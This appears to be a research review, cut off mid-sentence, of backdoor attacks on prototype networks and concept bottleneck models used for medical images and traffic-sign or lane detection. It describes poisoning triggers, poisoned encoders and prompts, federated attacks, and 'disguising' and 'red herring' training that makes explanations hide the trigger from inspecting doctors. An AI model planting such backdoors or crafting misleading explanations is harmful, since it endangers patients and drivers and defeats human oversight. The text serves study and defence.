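# Backdoor attacks on prototype and concept models in medicine and transport: does interpretability expose them?

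## What are backdoors, prototype networks and concept bottleneck models?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works normally. For example, a backdoored network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into "benign" and "malignant" correctly classifies a photograph of a melanoma as malignant, but classifies the same photograph as benign once someone adds a small coloured mark to the corner. The mark is an image-level trigger because it consists of pixels in the picture.

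Prototype networks and concept bottleneck models are image classifiers that base their predictions on parts a person can inspect. A prototype network scores an image by how closely its regions match example regions learned in training. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named properties, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", and then predicts the label from those properties alone. Researchers have planted backdoors in both types of model, even though one would expect their design to make a backdoor harder to hide. If a corner mark decides the diagnosis, the mark should appear among the reasons.

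### Backdoors and the faults that resemble them

According to *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), the first published backdoor attack was *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In *BadNets*, a user sends a network design to an outside trainer, who returns the trained weights. The user accepts the network if its accuracy on held-out examples reaches a target. A malicious trainer must therefore reach that target while making the network give every input that carries the trigger a different label from the one an honest network would give. In a targeted attack the trainer chooses that label in advance ("stop" becomes "speed limit"), while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. To do this, the trainer adds copies of training images with the trigger inserted and a false label attached, then trains the network mostly as usual.

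An adversarial example is also an altered input that a network misclassifies, but nobody has tampered with the network. The attacker searches for a change that fools it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first picks the trigger and then trains the network to respond to it. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models. They expect backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs are fixed, because neural networks routinely learn to detect a property of the input and treat inputs that have it differently.

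Label noise is human error in the labels of training data. An annotator who mislabels one lesion in twenty does so whether or not the photograph has a coloured mark. Because the network has no feature to link these errors to, they mostly reduce its general accuracy. An attacker's false labels always appear with the trigger, so the network can easily learn the link between them.

Backdoors are most closely related to shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data without being a valid reason for it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, demonstrated the effect of shortcuts by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species had its own kind of scenery during training, and then shuffling the scenery for the test. An ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, against 17.5% on the original photographs. Medical images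 contain such features without anyone adding them on purpose. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, show marks in skin photographs and bone X-rays that coincide with the diagnosis, and they describe these as triggers that already exist in the data. Inside the network, shortcuts and backdoors may not differ in kind, since both are learned links from an irrelevant feature to a label. They differ in their origin and in how likely a tester is to meet the feature by accident, because rulers and ink marks are common in hospital images, while the tester's images normally lack a backdoor trigger.

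### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and poisoning rate

Three measures describe a backdoor attack. Clean accuracy is the share of correct predictions on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack changes the prediction as intended. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered.

Gu and colleagues tested a detector for US traffic signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% without a backdoor and 89.3% with one, so a tester using only clean signs would see a difference of 0.7 percentage points. The backdoored version classified 90.3% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs.

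The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a share $q$ of the test images carries the trigger, the accuracy that a tester measures is

$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{triggered}}.$$

If the tester does not know the trigger, $q = 0$ and the second term vanishes. Even if one test image in a thousand happened to carry the trigger, and the network got only 9.7% of such images right, the measured accuracy would fall only from 89.3% to 89.2%. That drop is too small to detect, because chance alone moves the accuracy on a thousand test images by about one percentage point. High clean accuracy, which is one of the attacker's two aims, is therefore no evidence against a backdoor.

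The attack lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. But a user who has only the backdoored model has no version without the backdoor to compare it with. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

Attack success rates are not always comparable, because authors count different things. Baniecki and Biecek count every triggered input whose prediction changes, while the 90.3% above counts only stop signs classified as the attacker's chosen label. Stickers can also cause errors without a backdoor. The accuracy of the traffic-sign network without a backdoor dropped from 90.0% to 82.0% when the signs carried stickers, presumably because a sticker covers part of the sign. In the untargeted version of the attack, the backdoored network classified only 1.3% of the stickered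 signs correctly, so the sticker's ordinary effect explains little of that result.

Papers also differ in how they calculate poisoning rates. If an attacker adds 10 altered copies to 100 images, the rate is either 10% of the original number or 9.1% of the enlarged set. In the digit test, the attack worked when altered images made up only 10% of the data. Higher rates made the trigger more reliable but predictions on clean images slightly worse, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has a reason to alter few images. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* also describes attacks whose triggers people cannot perceive.

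Gu and colleagues found the backdoor in the traffic-sign network once they knew what to look for. Three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present. The layer's 256 channels have no names or pictures attached, and Gu and colleagues attribute the stealth of backdoors to this difficulty of interpreting neural networks. Prototype networks attach pictures to such channels, and concept bottleneck models attach names.

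### ProtoPNet

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, and demonstrated it on photographs of 200 bird species. An encoder, an ordinary convolutional network without its final layer, turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector of 128 to 512 numbers that describes one region of the photograph. Distances in the space of these vectors, called the latent space, measure similarity as the network has learned to encode it, which may differ from similarity as a person sees it.

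The model also stores a list of prototypes, ten for each class. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as a cell. For every prototype the model computes the squared distance $d^2$ to each of the 49 cells, turns the distances into similarity scores and keeps the highest:

$$s = \max_{\text{cells}} \; \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite. If it is 0.0001, a cell identical to the prototype scores 9.2, a cell at squared distance 0.01 scores 4.6, and a cell at squared distance 1 scores 0.7. Only the highest score counts, wherever in the picture it occurs. Enlarging the full grid of scores to the size of the photograph gives a heat map of where the match occurred.

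The last layer multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up for each class, a calculation that anyone can check by hand. In one published example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker matches a head prototype of that species with a score of 6.499 and a wing prototype with a score of 4.392. If these were the only prototypes of the class and each had a weight of 1, the value at which training starts, the class total would be 10.891. The softmax function then converts the class totals into probabilities. If a rival species scored 2.0 and 1.6, for a total of 3.6, the woodpecker's probability would be $1/(1+e^{-7.291})$, or 99.9%.

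Training has three stages, which are sometimes repeated. In the first, the encoder and the prototypes are trained together while the last layer stays frozen, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class. The training objective adds two terms to the usual classification error. The cluster term encourages each training image to have at least one cell close to a prototype of its own class, and the separation term penalises cells close to prototypes of other classes. At this point a prototype is a point in latent space with no corresponding picture.

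Prototype projection, the second stage, supplies the picture. It replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from any training image of the same class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z} \|z - p_j\|, \quad z \text{ from training images of the class of } p_j.$$

From then on, the prototype is identical to the encoding of a patch in a training photograph, and the user sees that patch. The displayed rectangle encloses the most strongly matching 5% of the heat map. It matters to a defender that the patches come from the training images, because if an attacker has altered some of those images, the altered patches can become prototypes too.

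The third stage keeps the encoder and prototypes fixed and adjusts only the last layer. It pushes that layer's negative weights towards zero so that the model relies less on reasoning such as "not a sparrow, therefore a finch".

Projection moves the prototypes, so it can change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the moves are small and the winning class leads by enough. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead is nearly 14 in the class totals, so the guarantee covers only very confident predictions. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same encoder without prototypes, and it was higher with two of the six encoders.

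### PIP-Net

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, proposed a later design that has no projection stage. It has no stored prototype vectors either. As *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) explains, the training objective makes the channels of the encoder's last layer serve as prototypes. Each cell of the grid distributes a total of 1 over the channels, of which there are 768 with one common encoder, and training pushes the cell to give nearly everything to a single channel. The highest value that channel $d$ reaches anywhere in the image is its presence score $p_d$, a number between 0 and 1. The score of class $k$ is then

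$$o_k = \sum_d p_d\, w_{d,k}, \qquad w_{d,k} \ge 0.$$

No weight is negative, so a prototype can add evidence for a class but never subtract it. More than 99% of the weights are zero.

Nauta and colleagues illustrate presence scores with the values 0.9, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0 for six prototypes. If these scores came from an image of a skin lesion, the fifth and sixth prototypes might count towards "malignant" with weights 2.0 and 1.5, and the first and fourth towards "benign" with weights 1.0 and 3.0. "Malignant" would then score 0.8 × 2.0 + 1.0 × 1.5 = 3.1 and "benign" 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.2, so the model would predict "malignant". With the weights fixed, a trigger can flip this prediction only by changing the presence scores. It might raise the fourth score to 1.0, which lifts "benign" to 3.9, or lower the fifth and sixth to 0.2, which reduces "malignant" to 0.7. Either change would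 be visible in the scores, but a doctor may or may not be able to identify its cause from the pictures beside them.

PIP-Net first learns its prototypes without class labels, then adds classification to its training objective. In the first stage, the training procedure makes two differently distorted views of each image and rewards the network for assigning the same patch to the same channel in both. A second term in the objective requires every channel to appear somewhere in each batch of images, because otherwise the network could assign every patch to the same channel.

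PIP-Net's pictures are also produced after training. To illustrate a prototype, the viewer runs a set of images through the trained network and displays the patches that activate the prototype's channel most, usually ten. These patches are a sample of what activates the channel and depend on which images the viewer supplies, whereas a ProtoPNet picture shows the patch that defines the prototype. If none of the supplied images contains the trigger, a PIP-Net channel that responds to the trigger will be illustrated with trigger-free patches or with none.

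Because class scores are plain sums, an image without any known prototype should score near zero for every class, and the model can then abstain. This worked well in the original tests. A network trained on cats and dogs, with its threshold set to accept 95% of pet photographs, wrongly accepted only 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this on medical data. Their PIP-Nets for skin lesions and bone X-rays accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained. A hospital should probably not rely on abstention to stop unfamiliar inputs.

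### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, the intermediate layer consists of properties that people have named in advance. Koh and colleagues write the model as $\hat y = f(g(x))$. The first stage $g$ turns an image $x$ into concept scores $\hat c$, and the second stage $f$ predicts the label $\hat y$ from those scores alone, hence the word "bottleneck". Someone has to provide concept labels for the training images, but not for the images the model later classifies.

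Their medical test used 36,369 data points from a study of knee osteoarthritis. The model had to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3, and the concepts were ten findings that radiologists use to assign that grade, including joint space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification. Their other test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The bird attributes were noisy, so the researchers used majority vote to give all birds of a species the same concept labels, whereas each knee image had its own labels.

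For example, suppose the first stage scores a knee image 2.0 for narrowing, 2.0 for bone spurs and 0.5 for calcification, and the second stage adds these scores using weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The predicted grade is 1.6 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 2.7. If a radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image and sets that score to 0, the prediction drops to 1.7. Researchers call this correction an intervention. It changes a value inside the model and doesn't show what would happen if a surgeon removed a real spur.

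There are three ways to train the two stages. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels and $g$ learns separately to predict them. In sequential training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the scores that the finished $g$ produces, errors included. In joint training both learn at once, by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

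where $L_Y$ measures the error on the label, $L_C$ the error on each concept, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. With $\lambda$ near zero the model becomes an ordinary network whose concept names mean little. The table gives the errors that Koh and colleagues measured.

| Training | What the second stage learns from | Knee grade, root mean squared error | Birds, share misclassified |
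|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | scores from the finished first stage | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | scores from a first stage that is still learning | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Predicting through concepts lowers accuracy on the bird data but not on the knee data. Joint training recovers most of the loss, probably through concept leakage, which means that the concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reduced the bottleneck to a single concept and found that a jointly trained model still passed on information about the label beyond that concept's value. Independent and sequential training do not encourage leakage, because the first stage is never trained to predict the label.

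The effect of interventions depends on how the model was trained. In a simulation on the knee data, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with the radiologists' recorded values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independently trained model did best, as expected, since its second stage had learned from true values. A joint model with a very small $\lambda$ got slightly worse when given the correct concepts. A program looked up the recorded values without a doctor taking part, and Koh and colleagues say that firmer claims would need careful studies with people.

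Because the label depends only on the concept scores, an attacker can also use a chosen combination of concept values as the trigger. This concept-level trigger requires no patch or sticker.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation covers one prediction. For PIP-Net, it consists of the prototypes found in the image, with their locations and weights. For a concept bottleneck model, it consists of the image's concept scores. A global explanation covers the whole model, listing every prototype or concept with its weights to the classes. On the bird data, Nauta and colleagues count about 495 prototypes in PIP-Net as a whole but only about 10 in a single prediction, of which 4 concern the predicted class. For ProtoPNet, both figures are 2,000, which is more than most people will read.

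A concept bottleneck model has a short global explanation only if its second stage is simple. The bird models used a single layer of weights, which one can print as a table. The knee models used a small three-layer network, so no single number measures how much a bone spur affects the prediction.

Local explanations of clean images cannot show a backdoor's trigger, because those images do not contain it. A global explanation could list a prototype devoted to the trigger even if no test image activates that prototype, but only if the backdoor has its own prototype and does not work through ordinary ones.

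### The case for using them in medicine

The best-known argument for such models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of ProtoPNet, who in a 2019 article urged people who make high-stakes decisions to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models. As Baniecki and Biecek report it, her argument is about post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training for a network that was not built to be readable. Such explanations only approximate what the network does, and they can be wrong. A prototype or concept model calculates its prediction from the parts it displays, so its explanation cannot misrepresent the calculation in that way. These models also have a practical attraction in medicine, where many diagnoses already rest on a standard list of findings, and a doctor who can check each finding can correct the model.

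*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype models, gives three reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its decision layer is a simple linear model, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. A backdoor can leave the first two true but undermine the third, which is the only one the architecture does not guarantee.

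Medical researchers have used both kinds of model. Prototype networks exist for tissue slides, skin lesions, mammograms and brain tumours. *PIPNet3D* (2024) adapts PIP-Net to detect Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans, and *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) includes a PIP-Net in its work on chest X-rays. Besides the knee grading, Koh and colleagues cite an earlier concept model that diagnoses retinal disease by first predicting human-readable concepts. There are fewer examples in transport. The original ProtoPNet and PIP-Net experiments included a dataset of 196 car models, but the task was to identify the car in a photograph, which has little relevance to driving.

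## Who could plant a backdoor in a medical or driving model, and what do the rules require?

A hospital or carmaker seldom builds an image classifier alone. It takes images from partner clinics or test fleets, pays annotators to label them, downloads a network that someone else has trained, and sometimes hires a firm to finish the training. Any of these suppliers could plant a backdoor. An annotator can change labels but not weights, but a firm that trains the model can change everything, including the prototypes or concepts that doctors later see as the model's reasons.

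### Images, labels and concept annotations

A clinic that only supplies images can add the trigger to some of them and label them falsely, but the developer still chooses the architecture, runs the training and can inspect the data. Inspecting the labels does not always reveal an attack. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes two attacks on networks that find lane markings, and in one of them every altered image keeps its correct annotation.

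Such an attacker has to decide how many images to alter and how conspicuous to make the trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculated how one trades off against the other. In their model the attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a share $\pi$ of one class and relabels those examples. A linear classifier, which cannot form new features, responds only to the shift in the average of the relabelled examples, and the attack's success depends on $\pi\alpha^2$. A network that learns its own features can form a detector for the trigger, and success then depends on $\pi\alpha^4$. For a fixed success rate, the necessary trigger strength is therefore

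$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}\ \text{(linear)}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}\ \text{(feature learning)}.$$

An attacker who cuts the altered share from 1% to 0.01% needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the network. In both cases, clean accuracy changes only by an amount of order $\pi^2$, which is tiny when $\pi$ is small. The proof covers a single artificial neuron, and the supporting experiments used synthetic data and small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, so the exponents are at best a rough guide for medical images.

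The encoders in prototype and concept models normally learn features, so the second law probably fits them better. A developer could freeze a downloaded encoder and train only the layers above it. This might force an attacker who supplies images to use a stronger trigger, but it would leave any backdoor in the encoder intact.

ProtoPNet's projection step turns training patches into prototypes, so an altered training image can both help plant the backdoor and show the trigger. In PIP-Net, the person who chooses the images that illustrate the prototypes cannot change a prediction, but could leave out every image that shows the trigger.

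Only concept models can be attacked through their concept annotations. The attacker alters recorded concept values and labels so that a chosen combination of concepts leads to a chosen class. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) aims to counter this threat. The attacker can hide the changes among many annotations, such as the roughly 364,000 concept values in the knee study by Koh and colleagues. Their bird labels were decided by majority vote, which would have overruled an annotator who changed the labels for a few birds, but the knee labels had no such filter.

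### Downloaded encoders

Developers of both kinds of model usually start from an encoder that someone else trained on a large general collection of images. According to *The Platonic Defense* (2026), an attacker can backdoor such an encoder by poisoning the unlabelled images used to train it or by altering its weights after training. If the encoder's publisher gathers its images from the web, an attacker can poison them without any contact with the publisher or the hospital.

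Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives when the user retrains the model for a new task. They took their backdoored network for US traffic signs, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained the remaining layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network retrained the same way from a backdoor-free original. On signs with the sticker, the figures were 61.6% and 70.2%. Part of the backdoor had survived, but the attacker could no longer choose which wrong answer the network gave, because the Swedish classes were new. When the researchers amplified the neurons that respond to the sticker, the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 45.1% on stickered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

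The neurons that responded to the sticker in the US network also responded to it in the Swedish one. Since PIP-Net's prototypes are channels of its encoder, a PIP-Net built on a backdoored encoder could inherit a channel that responds to the trigger as a prototype, or its own training might overwrite that channel. Gu and colleagues worked with ordinary networks, so their result doesn't show which would happen.

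Testing an encoder before adapting it may not reveal a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a backdoor that researchers built to stay dormant until the user adapts the downloaded model through prompt learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In one test before adaptation, the trigger worked on 0.10% of images, the same rate as in a model without a backdoor. After adaptation, it worked on close to 99%. The attack also requires the user to follow the provider's recommended label mapping. ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and the concept models of Koh and colleagues do not use prompt learning, so this attack doesn't directly apply to them.

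### Outside trainers

A firm that trains or adapts the model for a client has more power than any other supplier. It sees the client's data, chooses the training objective and returns a finished product, which the client can check only on its own clean images. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studied this arrangement with four medical foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on pairs of medical images and text. Such a model classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each diagnosis. Prompt learning adapts the model by adjusting a few numbers placed in front of the diagnosis names, without changing the network.

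In this scenario, the client sends clean labelled images and receives a backdoored prompt. As is usual for a backdoor, one term of the training objective rewards correct answers on clean images, and another rewards the attacker's answer on triggered ones. The attacker optimises the trigger together with the prompt. Training used only 32 images per class with a poisoning rate of 5%, or about three altered images for a two-class task.

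The researchers ran the attack on six sets of chest X-rays and tissue slides, in twelve combinations of model and dataset. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class, ranged from 82% to 100%. In eleven of the twelve combinations, clean accuracy either rose or fell by at most three percentage points. In the twelfth it dropped from 58.5% to 47.2%, which an attentive client could notice.

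Khan and colleagues also consider an attacker who posts the backdoored prompt in a public repository, where users may combine it with a different model. Prompts made for one chest X-ray model, MedCLIP, kept nearly all their effect on another, BioMedCLIP, but prompts made for BioMedCLIP lost much more of their effect on MedCLIP. Some newer concept models use this kind of image-and-text network to score their named concepts, so a backdoored prompt might affect them too, but the experiments did not test any concept models.

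An outside trainer could plant a backdoor in a prototype or concept model and would also control its explanations. Baniecki and Biecek's attack on PIP-Net is the only peer-reviewed backdoor test of a prototype network on medical images.

### Federated training

In federated training, several hospitals build a model together without pooling their images. Each hospital trains on its own data and sends the result to a server, which averages the results and returns the average for the next round. A dishonest hospital controls its own data, its training and what it sends. It doesn't control the server or the other hospitals, but its contribution enters the average that every hospital receives.

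In *BAPFL*, Zeng, Lou and colleagues (2025) attacked prototype-based federated learning, in which participants exchange prototypes instead of model weights. A prototype here is the average feature vector of all images in a class, not an image part that a doctor could inspect.

Older attacks did badly against this variant. In one comparison, they succeeded more than 80% of the time when participants shared whole models, but only about 10 to 20% of the time when participants shared class averages. Zeng and colleagues say this is because the poisoned averages influence how other participants' models encode images but do not change their final decision layers, and because some participants have no images of the attacker's chosen class, so their models never learn to predict it. When the researchers gave every participant such images, the attack worked better.

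Their own attack pushes the shared averages away from the features of triggered images and prepares a separate trigger for each possible target class. With 20 participants, 10 to 40% of them dishonest, it succeeded on 77 to 91% of triggered images, compared with 10 to 56% for two older attacks. The data were handwritten characters and small pictures of everyday objects, not medical or driving data. Hospitals training a ProtoPNet together would presumably share both the encoder and the stored prototypes. That is closer to sharing whole models, so the resistance that Zeng and colleagues found should not reassure them.

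### Evidence from medical imaging

*FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) makes the broadest comparison on ordinary medical networks. One can describe any image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine detail, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The trigger is a change to some of the amplitudes rather than a patch. The attack keeps the phases, so shapes stay in place and the picture looks almost unchanged.

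They tested it on three tasks. The first was sorting 25,331 skin photographs into eight diagnoses, where success means the network gives the attacker's diagnosis. The second was outlining tumours in kidney CT scans from 210 cases, where success is the share of tumour pixels marked as healthy organ. The third was finding image artefacts in 2,147 frames of endoscopy video, where success is the share of artefacts labelled as instruments. Poisoning rates were 10% for the skin task and higher for the other two. The table compares the attack with three older kinds of trigger.

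| Trigger | Skin diagnosis | Kidney tumour outline | Endoscopy artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 99.9% | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| Second image blended in | 99.9% | 67.6% | 16.3% |
| Slight warping | 99.4% | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Changed amplitudes | 99.5% | 71.4% | 16.6% |

Skin diagnosis was easy to attack with any of the triggers. The amplitude trigger lowered clean accuracy only from 86.2% to 85.4%, and it worked on more than 99% of images for every target diagnosis, including harmless mole, which an attacker would choose to hide a melanoma. The endoscopy attack mostly failed. The results therefore show a clear vulnerability in classification, the task that prototype and concept models perform, but not in medical models generally.

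In a separate test, Feng and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which computes a heat map of the image regions behind a network's prediction. The heat map highlighted the trigger when it was a patch, a blended image or a warping. When the trigger was a change in amplitudes, the heat map resembled that of a network without a backdoor, since this trigger has no particular location. Prototype networks also explain predictions by marking places in the image, so a trigger spread over the whole image could be hard to see in their explanations too. This is an inference, because the experiment used ordinary networks and a post-hoc method.

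In its simplest form, the amplitude attack also responded in 83% of cases when an unrelated image replaced the real trigger image, so a tester might find the backdoor by accident. Feng and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalises these false alarms, and the rate fell to 7%.

### Evidence from driving

In the first transport experiment, Gu and colleagues tested a backdoor on a real stop sign as well as on edited digital photographs. They stuck a note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This result came from a single photograph, and the network could recognise only three groups of signs.

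In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger physical test. The attacker in their scenario controls the training, uploads the finished model to a public platform, and marks real signs with a trigger that stays invisible until the attacker activates it from a distance. The researchers attacked two object detectors and two vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. They tried to make the models overlook a sign, see a sign on a blank board, or misread a sign.

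Yuan and colleagues took 104 photographs of signs with the trigger. The attack worked on at least 98 of them (94.2%) for every combination of model, training data and attack aim, and on all of them for several combinations. Detection of clean signs fell by 0.14 percentage points on average. The main photographs were taken from a fixed position five metres from the sign under controlled light, and the attack succeeded markedly less often beyond 20 metres. Yuan and colleagues argue that a car decides only when it is near enough to read the sign, but they tested the models on phone photographs and did not test a moving car.

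Research on lane detection has come closer to actual driving. The 2022 study of lane-marking networks attacked four networks, then tested the result on two unmanned vehicles. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) addresses changes in viewpoint and lighting, and defines four attack goals: making the lanes disappear, straighten, rotate or shift sideways. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a world model, a network that generates the next frames of the road scene for a separate planner. When a particular kind of rider appears, the backdoored model erases the rider from the predicted frames. The planner then drives straight on, whereas in a clean system it swerves left. Because the planner itself needs no backdoor, an explanation of its decision would correctly show that it planned for an empty road.

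All of these are demonstrations by researchers. There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker using a backdoor against a medical or driving model in service. Help Net Security reports the same for BadBone. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because accident investigators would look for a backdoor only if they suspected one.

No one seems to have published a backdoor test on a prototype or concept model for driving. Any claim about how such a model would behave in a vehicle therefore rests on indirect evidence from attacks on ordinary driving networks and on prototype or concept models that classify birds, animals or medical images.

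### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (manipulation of the training data) and model poisoning (manipulation of pretrained components). These terms cover supplied images and downloaded encoders. Article 10 adds data governance duties that cover the data's origin and annotation, so it also applies to concept labels.

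Under the EU AI Act, diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk when it needs an outside body's approval as a medical device. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028. The original 2024 Act placed medical devices in the regulated-products group.

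The Act is weaker on the supply chain. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. But it exempts suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A hospital supplier that downloads a free image encoder may therefore be responsible for the encoder's security without having a right to know how its makers trained it.

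Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, but the Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The main existing rule is UN Regulation No. 155, which applies in the EU and many other countries. Manufacturers must run a cybersecurity management system that covers their suppliers and have an authority approve it. The regulation covers vehicle software and communications in general and has no specific test for poisoned training data. ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard, describes the engineering process behind such a system. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs or by errors in AI components. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under the cybersecurity standards.

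In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025 that lists data poisoning among the threats manufacturers should consider in their applications. A final version may since have replaced the draft, but FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers even in final form. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is binding, and it requires makers of connected devices to submit a list of their software components, including open-source ones. The section does not mention training data or model weights, so a list could satisfy it without showing where an encoder came from.

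*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes backdoors in medical imaging as an established research area, but one with few public detection tools that manufacturers can install. It reports its results using terms from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that has separate entries for poisoned training data and backdoored models. The catalogue gives security teams a common vocabulary but imposes no requirements.

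None of these laws treats interpretability as evidence of security. In the AI Act, Article 13 requires that users can interpret a system's output, Article 14 requires human oversight, and Article 15 deals with attacks. The FDA draft also discusses transparency to users separately from cybersecurity. Article 15 does not prescribe particular techniques, so a manufacturer could still present inspecting prototypes or concepts as one of its detection measures. It would then need evidence that the inspection finds backdoors.

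## How is a backdoor planted in a prototype network, and what do its explanations then show?

Baniecki and Biecek's experiments with PIP-Net are the only direct evidence on whether inspecting prototypes reveals a backdoor in a medical model. Baniecki and Biecek first released the study in March 2025, and *Machine Learning* published the peer-reviewed version later that year. In one part, they gave a bird classifier prototypes from photographs of cars. In the other, they planted backdoors in networks that classify skin photographs and bone X-rays, then examined the networks' explanations.

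### Naive, disguising and red herring attacks

Suppose a network correctly classifies a skin lesion as benign, but adding a small patch to the corner of the photograph changes its prediction to "malignant". The explanation a doctor sees beside that prediction depends on what the attacker trained the network to do.

In a naive backdoor, the attacker trains the network only to give the wrong label. Only the patch has changed in the photograph, so the network may well respond with a prototype located on the patch. If the reasons shown for a cancer diagnosis include a rectangle around a mark in the corner of the image, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis.

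In a disguising attack, the attacker also trains the network to keep its explanation close to the original. The rectangles stay on the lesion and nearly the same prototypes appear, but the label changes.

In a red herring attack, the explanation changes to support the wrong label. The network marks parts of the lesion that resemble its malignant prototypes, so the doctor gets a plausible reason, unrelated to the patch, for the diagnosis.

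The claim that a naive backdoor in a prototype network would be easy to see rests on examples rather than a measured rate. Baniecki and Biecek illustrate it with a skin photograph in which one prototype highlights the trigger, but they do not report how often this happens, and their tables cover only the disguising and red herring attacks. *Explainability Matters* (2021) adds some support, having found that explanations of an ordinary chest X-ray network could locate a small visible trigger.

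The two more elaborate attacks take their names from research on post-hoc explanations. According to an earlier survey by Baniecki and Biecek, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), Noppel and colleagues introduced both attacks on ordinary networks, using pictures of everyday objects and German traffic signs. They manipulated only the explanation of the predicted class. That is not enough for a PIP-Net, because a doctor can also check the prototypes for the other class to see why the network did not choose it, and those prototypes might point to the trigger. Baniecki and Biecek therefore trained the network so that the attacker controls the explanations of all classes at once, which they call a key challenge.

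### What the attacker's training rewards

The attacker copies a trained PIP-Net, keeps the original unchanged as a reference, and trains the copy further. For this training, the attacker adds versions of the training images that contain the trigger and have the opposite label, so a benign lesion with the trigger is labeled malignant and a malignant one is labeled benign.

The training objective rewards the copy for predicting the true label on clean images and the opposite label on triggered ones. These rewards alone would produce a naive backdoor. The objective also rewards the copy for encoding clean images as the reference does, so that explanations of clean images change little. The disguising attack, but not the red herring attack, adds a reward for encoding a triggered image as the reference encodes the same image without the trigger. Both attacks keep PIP-Net's usual requirement that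 the network use its whole range of prototypes.

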